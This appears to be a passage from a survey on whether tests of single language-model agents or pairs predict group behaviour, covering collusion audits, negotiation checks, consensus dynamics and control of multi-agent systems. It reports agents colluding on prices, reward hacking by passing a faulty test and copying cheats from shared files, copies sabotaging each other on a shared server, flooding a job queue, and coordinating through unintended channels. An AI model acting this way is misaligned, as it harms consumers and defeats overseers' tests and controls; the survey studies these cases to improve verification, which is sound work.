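### Sellers that pass the audit

An auditor has to estimate what a seller would have earned at prices it did not charge. The 2024 audit therefore requires the seller to try every price with some probability. The 2025 version drops this requirement and uses the highest regret consistent with the data, so a seller that experiments too little may fail the audit even if it competes. Both audits need a lot of data, so they suit online markets with frequent sales.

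The auditor also needs to know the seller's costs. If two sellers with no costs always charge £10, each earns £5 a round and could have earned £9 by charging £9. But if their costs could plausibly be £9, the same record shows no regret, because charging £9 would leave no profit. When Hartline and colleagues simulated Q-learning sellers that charged high prices, the audit found high regret when the assumed range of costs was narrow and around the true cost, but low regret when the range extended far above it.

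Correlated bids are harder to detect. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. If two bidders independently draw their bids uniformly between 0 and 1, the winning bid averages 2/3. If they always share the same draw, it averages 1/2. The seller loses a quarter of its revenue, but the distribution of each bidder's bids is unchanged. As long as the bidders share a new draw each round, a test that uses only one bidder's record will flag them exactly as often as it flags honest bidders, however much data it has.

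Auditing regret may not help either. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, correlated bidders had no more swap regret than independent bidders whose bids contained the same amount of random variation. An audit that tolerated enough noise to pass the independent bidders would therefore pass the correlated ones too. This is consistent with the theorem about swap regret, which applies when regret vanishes. Xu and colleagues have proved only part of this result and conjecture the rest.

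An interaction-level check works much better in this case. In simulations with enough data, comparing the same bidders in pairs revealed the correlation almost every time. Xu and colleagues also had 20 language models each bid under three different prompts. After allowing for the information that both bidders could see, bids from two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.053, while bids from different models had almost none. This effect is real but small, narrowing the average gap between the winning bid and the mean bid by less than 3% if the unexplained parts of the bids follow bell curves.

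Pairwise checks are less useful in real markets. In 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, many pairs of bidders were already strongly correlated, sometimes because one firm lawfully operated several bidding identities. To keep false alarms at 5%, a test would have to ignore correlations below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, and more data would not lower that threshold. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators count how many independent decision-makers a market has, instead of trying to identify conspiracies.

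### Language-model sellers that agree on prices

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight language-model agents. Each had a wholesale cost of 10 and was told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

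Anthropic then removed all direct communication, but the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Anthropic regards this as collusion too, and links it to the tendency of similar agents to make similar choices.

The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with identical costs also charge the same in a competitive market. How far prices stay above the wholesale cost of 10 matters more. If five agents all charge 15 and share the sales equally, each earns an average of 1 per item sold in the market, but could have earned 4.99 by charging a penny less and taking every sale. An audit of any one agent would find this missed profit, or regret, whether the agents had agreed on the price in private, copied it from a public list or arrived at it separately. Because the wholesale cost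 is known, the agents also can't pass as sellers with higher costs.

### Checking negotiation messages

A regulator or platform could also check messages before they arrive. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* places a program between the agents to check each message against the rules of the negotiation. In bargaining, for example, offers must come in turn, nobody may change the deadline, and the proposed shares must not add up to more than the total available. In sealed auctions, bidders may not see each other's bids before the auction closes. The program sends back any message that breaks a hard rule and flags suspicious ones, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the previous one.

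In one task, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as highly as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. Giving each agent all of its preferred good produces a total value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly produces 300. Albayaydh and Zhao, who ran the study, tested two Llama models in 30 negotiations per condition:

| Model | Average share of the best total, without checks | With checks | Standard deviation, without checks | With checks |
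|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 78.2% | 15.2 points | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.5% | 82.8% | 6.6 points | 5.8 points |

The checks made results more consistent but hardly changed the average. With or without them, the smaller model did little better than the 75% that an even split would have scored. Requiring shares to add up correctly does not help agents find a better trade.

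The second task was an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy, whatever the others do, is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. The three agents valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. With the checks on, the agent that valued it most won all 30 auctions with either model. With Llama 4 Scout, that agent bid exactly 90 every time, but with Llama 3.1 it did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100.

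These errors did no harm, because every bid in that range beat 65. But if a rival had bid 80, a bid of 75 would have lost an item worth 90. If a rival had bid 95, a bid of 100 would have won it at a loss. The program cannot detect such errors, because it receives the bid but not the item's value to the bidder.

The checks also miss manipulation in ordinary language, such as a misleading argument attached to a valid offer, and they have nothing to inspect when agents coordinate through public prices. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that an owner could change how an agent bargains by replacing its model, with no sign of the change at the protocol level. They tested only two models from one family, each paired only with copies of itself, so the results may not hold for stronger models or mixed groups.

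## Do tests of one agent or a pair predict a group of language-model agents?

The last premise in the case for local verification is that deployed agents behave as the local model describes and interact only through the channels in it. An engineer can compare a model of a cruise control with the cruise control's code, but can only measure what a language-model agent does in some situations and hope that it does the same in others. Since 2024, several teams have measured single agents and also run the whole group, so their results can show how well tests of single agents predict the group's behaviour.

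### A bias that appears with experience

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. At each turn, two agents drawn at random each pick a name from a short list. If the names match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent sees a record of its last five turns but is not told that it belongs to a group. With each of four models from Meta and Anthropic, the agents came to use a single name.

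The researchers then cut the list to two letters, Q and M. Agents with no record chose each letter about half the time, but the groups favoured M. To find out why, the researchers gave one model, Llama 3.1 70B, invented records of earlier turns. It chose M 50.8% of the time on its first turn and 48.7% on its second, neither clearly different from an even split, but 56.3% on its third.

The difference comes from how the model reacts to mixed records. An agent that has failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, next plays M 85% of the time. If the letters in that history are swapped, it plays Q only 45% of the time. This imbalance grows because M then appears in more successful matches, and agents repeat what has worked.

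A test of a fresh agent would have missed this bias, but a test of one agent with a two-turn record would have caught it. The tester can write that record by hand, so the test doesn't need a second agent. How firmly a group will hold to its choice is harder to predict from such a test. When Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, the share of these agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

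Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, turned the idea into a method of prediction. This is the study, mentioned earlier, in which the size of a group could reverse its choice. With two words, each turn has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers five turns can have

$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + 4^3 + 4^4 + 4^5 = 1{,}365$$

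different records. For each record, the researchers extracted the model's probability of choosing each word. They then simulated groups by drawing from these stored probabilities, which gave results close to those from running the models directly.

The experiments covered 11 pairs of words and four models. For "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference, but groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two. For "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent preferred "straight", while groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". When a group could reach agreement, the winning word became certain once the group was large enough. The size needed ranged from two agents to about 10,000.

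Baronchelli, a co-author of both studies, sees this dependence on size as a reason to study populations. But the approach is close to what supporters of local verification propose, because the prediction was calculated entirely from single-agent data, with mean-field equations for very large groups.

The method depends on agents having few possible records. With ten words instead of two, the number of five-turn records rises from 1,365 to about ten billion. If the agents could also write a sentence to each other, nobody could list all the possible records.

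### The group size at which agreement fails

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, used a single measured number to predict how large a group can be and still agree. Their agents each hold one of two meaningless opinions. At every step, a randomly chosen agent sees a list of everyone else's opinions and chooses again. Let $m$ be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, so $m = 0.2$ when the group is split 60 to 40. For nearly all the models they tested, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

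$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[1 + \tanh(\beta m)].$$

The number $\beta$ measures how strongly the model follows a majority. If $\beta = 1$ and 60% of the group hold an opinion, an agent chooses it about 60% of the time, so the majority has no tendency to grow. If $\beta = 2$, the agent chooses it 69% of the time, and the majority grows until about 98% of the group agree.

Complete agreement takes more. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent dissents with probability $1/(e^{2\beta}+1)$, which is 1.8% for $\beta = 2$. A group of 50 then has 0.9 dissenters on average and will often have none. A group of 1,000 has 18 and will almost never have none. The average number of dissenters falls to about one when

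$$\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N,$$

which is the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues use for a group of $N$ agents.

They measured $\beta$ with lists of different lengths and found that for most models it fell as the list grew. The predicted limit is the group size at which $\beta$ drops below the threshold, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In full simulations with Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, the time needed to agree rose steeply as groups approached these limits, so measuring one agent had predicted the group's behaviour well.

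Newer models behave differently. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement on six models and found that $\beta$ did not fall with list length for Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek. Itkin concludes that these models have no critical group size, but defines consensus more loosely, as a lasting majority, which requires only $\beta > 1$. DeepSeek's $\beta$ stayed at about 1.9, so roughly 97% of a group of any size would hold the same opinion. By the stricter threshold, DeepSeek agents would find complete agreement hard to reach in groups larger than about 45.

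Itkin also tested why $\beta$ falls for GPT-4o. Adding one sentence to the prompt with the number of agents on each side stopped the decline and removed the limit, which Itkin had put at about 900 agents with the original prompt. GPT-4o could also tell which opinion was more common in lists of any length when that was the only question. The model apparently reads the list well enough but uses it poorly while deciding something else. The critical size therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

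*Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, an AlphaGalileo press release for a study published in *Science Advances* in 2026, warns that agents can agree completely on a bad decision.

### Measuring an agent in its place in the network

In the studies above, any agent could meet or see any other. Agents on a social network see only their own contacts, and some have many more contacts than others. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated 1,000 agents that each decided whether to share a political post. Besides the post, each agent was told only how many accounts it followed and how many of them supported the post.

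Baumann and Starnini put this question to a small open model, Mistral 7B, 200 times for each combination of $m$ supporting contacts out of $k$. This gave them $f(m,k)$, the probability of sharing on a single occasion. An agent that declines gets another chance each time one more contact shares. Once $m$ contacts have shared, the probability that the agent has too is therefore

$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\,[1 - f(j,k)].$$

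For example, an agent that shares with probability 0.1 on each of three occasions shares at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%.

Mean-field equations for networks that used $F$ predicted how far posts would spread and how many initial sharers a post would need to reach half the agents. The predictions closely matched the full simulations, although two of the four posts took off slightly earlier than predicted.

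The predictions failed when the measurement left out the number of contacts. An agent with 2 supporters among 10 contacts almost never shared, but with 20 among 100, the same fraction, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. When Baumann and Starnini averaged over numbers of contacts, they usually predicted too much spreading, but for a post about gun rights on a sparse network, they missed a cascade that reached most of the agents. Measuring the agent in one large group, as De Marzo and colleagues did, almost always gave an error at least as large.

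Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that their success was to be expected, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. They tested only one model and one prompt, yet still needed about two million queries per post. If agents have five contacts on average, a cascade among 1,000 of them involves at most about 5,000 decisions, so the same number of queries would be enough for about 400 direct simulations. The local measurements are worth making mainly when an engineer wants predictions for many different networks.

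Agents that exchange written arguments are harder to measure in this way. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran about 10,000 groups, usually of 32 agents with different personas, which sent each other messages and revised their opinions over eight rounds. They then fitted a compact model in which each agent has its own leaning and each contact pulls or pushes its opinion. The model predicted opinions on new questions and in kinds of network that they had not used for fitting. The study shows that a few numbers about influence between pairs can summarise a great deal of conversation. But because they fitted the model to agents already talking in groups, it does not show that anyone could have obtained those numbers from isolated agents.

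### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. This is closer to a real safety problem than opinions about meaningless options, which do little harm. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and preregistered the design and predictions of each.

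Each agent received a programming problem in which one test checked for a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that listed each teammate's previous submission and labelled it accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

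Vaid concludes that evaluating agents in isolation misses this kind of misalignment. The experiments are much more favourable to interaction-level tests. In many of them the teammates were not even running. Vaid gave an agent a file containing code that an earlier agent had written, and changed one detail at a time. Since one agent's output had become another's input, this tests an interaction, although only one agent is active. A single accepted cheat was enough to show the effect:

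| Model | No cheat in the file | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test.

Luna's 44% in the first column is far above the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Testing one agent with the exact instructions planned for the team could therefore have revealed much of the problem.

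Rejecting the cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. A proof that every submission passes through a competent reviewer would not have ruled this out, because the rejected code stayed in the shared file. A warning from an honest agent worked better. In a team with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat.

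### From one cheat to a network

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without any labels. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the other 191 were free to choose. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid did not assign most of the cheating neighbours at random, so part of this gap may come from other differences between networks, such as whether honest agents posted warnings.

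On one problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and three rounds later 30% did. At most six of the 191 free agents, or about 3%, could see the planted agent's code, so most of the early cheating must have started elsewhere.

In a further experiment, Vaid showed agents six honest teammates whose correct code had failed the faulty test. Of these agents, 14% cheated, although they had not been shown any cheating. None cheated when the record was empty. Agents in the networks were surrounded by honest neighbours who kept failing, so this test would predict a cheating rate near 14% there. An interaction-level test can therefore reproduce the effect, but an engineer worried about copying would have tested agents with a cheating neighbour and had little reason to try six honest ones. Vaid ran this test to explain cheating that had already appeared in the networks.

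On a second problem, none of the agents cheated in any round, although each network again contained a planted cheater. A rate measured on one task may therefore be useless for predicting the rate on another. Seeing a cheat accepted also had a larger effect within one conversation than when it was passed on through notes. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

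### Copies that make the same choice

Groups can also go wrong because agents built on the same model often make identical choices, as they did in Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, which included the pricing game. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title.

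An engineer could have predicted the clash of names by running a single agent 30 times and comparing the answers. Mistakes that depend on the situation are much harder to predict. As with probabilistic contracts, one misleading input can affect every copy, so the copies' failures are correlated.

This undermines calculations that rely on individual errors cancelling out. Suppose each of $N$ agents fails with probability $p$, and the correlation between any two failures is $\rho$. The variance of the fraction that fail is

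$$p(1-p)\left[\frac{1}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\rho\right].$$

If the agents are independent, $\rho = 0$ and the variance shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If $\rho > 0$, the variance never falls below $p(1-p)\rho$. For 10,000 agents that each fail 1% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.1 percentage points if they are independent and 7 points if $\rho = 0.5$. In the correlated case, fewer than 1% of the agents would fail on most days, but on a few days a large part of the group would fail together.

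Fluid model checking treats agents in a large population as independent, so shared mistakes of this kind would make its results misleading. Statistical model checking requires only that the runs be independent, so it still works when agents share mistakes, provided each run draws a new situation for the whole group. If every run uses the same prompts and documents, the engineer learns only about that situation.

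Anthropic describes another experiment in which agents submitted jobs to a system that could handle only a few. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. The total load is the sum of the agents' requests, but testing one agent on an idle system would probably not reveal it, because an agent that gets a place at once has no reason to keep asking. The test would need a queue that is already full.

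### Agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic also had three copies of a model work on the same server, each assigned to rewrite the same program in a different language. At first, the copies had no information about one another. Copies of every model tested soon treated the others' work as deliberate interference and began to sabotage it, for example by locking the other copies out of the server or stopping their programs.

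Anthropic ran this 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or did not end. A single agent given the task would have had no other agent to fight. Two agents with conflicting instructions would probably have been enough to start the conflict, but Anthropic doesn't report a two-agent version.

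Each model had only 120 runs, so an outcome that never occurred could still have a probability of up to about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic also built the conflict into the task, so the results do not measure how often deployed agents receive incompatible instructions.

One of the clearest contrasts between one agent and several comes from an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. Their shared facts favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that together favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Across 400 trials per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of agents using the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. The agents could evaluate the evidence but often failed to share it or to act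 on what others shared.

### Which check would have been enough

The table lists the smallest test that would probably have revealed each result. The entries for Anthropic's experiments are inferences, because Anthropic ran only the larger versions.

| Result | Smallest test likely to reveal it | Level | What remains to be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical names (Anthropic) | One agent, run many times | Agent | Whether the clash does any damage |
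| Bias in the naming game (Flint Ashery and colleagues) | One agent with a record of two turns | Interaction | Which word wins in a group of a given size |
| Failure to agree (De Marzo and colleagues) | One agent shown lists of different lengths | Interaction | Whether a new prompt moves the limit |
| Cascades of sharing (Baumann and Starnini) | One agent, tested at every number of contacts | Interaction | The shape of the real network |
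| Copied cheating (Vaid) | One agent and one accepted cheat | Interaction | Where cheats start and how far they spread |
| Flooded queue (Anthropic) | One agent facing a full queue | Interaction | How many agents the system can serve |
| Sabotage (Anthropic) | Two agents with conflicting instructions | Interaction | Whether more agents make a truce harder |
| Unshared facts (Anthropic) | Two agents with different facts | Interaction | How the result changes with group size |

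Almost every result has an interaction-level test that would expose it, so local verification is more promising than the common claim that groups are unpredictable suggests. But most of these tests are obvious only in hindsight, because an engineer has to know to test a full queue, a two-turn record or six failing neighbours. Running the group is one way to find such situations, since the agents produce them without anyone thinking of them first.

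The last column also contains questions that a pass or fail on one interaction cannot answer. Researchers have equations that forecast group behaviour from local measurements for sharing and naming. Vaid offers none for cheating, and the difference between the two problems suggests that any forecast would need new measurements for each task.

### Testing properties instead of scenarios

Engineers could also look for traits that matter in many situations, so they wouldn't have to guess which situation to test. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli proposes evaluating specific properties of agents instead of simulating whole scenarios, such as whether an agent keeps its commitments even when this puts it at a disadvantage, whether it can judge whom to trust, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would have to establish how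 each property affects the outcome of interactions, and separately measure how strongly a given agent shows it.

Tilli gives several reasons to distrust simulated scenarios, especially classic games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. These games are much simpler than real interactions, and language models have probably read about them in training. Small changes in wording can alter the agents' behaviour even when the incentives stay the same. Agents may also recognise that they are being tested. An agent that is bad at pursuing goals may cooperate only because it fails to notice that it could gain by cheating, which gives false reassurance. This last concern seems less pressing for the agents in Anthropic's server experiment, which pursued their goals too persistently.

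Her list has about two dozen properties in five groups: what motivates the agent, how it models itself and others, how it communicates and makes commitments, how it treats norms, and how well it reasons strategically. She doesn't say which are desirable, because that depends on the agent's other properties and the setting it works in. As Vaid's results illustrate, an agent that readily adopts its team's norms is useful in an honest team but may copy cheating once the system appears to approve of it.

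Tilli acknowledges that earlier analysis may lose its value if researchers have overlooked or badly defined an important property, and that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another. She therefore still includes simulated scenarios to test whether agents with known properties interact as predicted. Luna shows how much a property can vary with context. Its rate of cheating ranged from 0% to 100% depending on what it had just read, so a single honesty score would predict very little about its behaviour. A more useful measure would take context into account, such as the probability of cheating given the instructions, the task and the contents of the shared file. Measuring that would take many of the scenarios that the approach was meant to replace.

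Neither properties nor local tests cover channels of influence that the tester has left out. Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents involved in incidents in 2026 coordinated through channels that nobody had intended them to use. Measuring how an agent responds to messages, votes or shared files gives no information about a channel missing from the test. To rely on the premise, an engineer must separately examine the computers and networks on which the agents run for evidence that the deployed system blocks every other channel.
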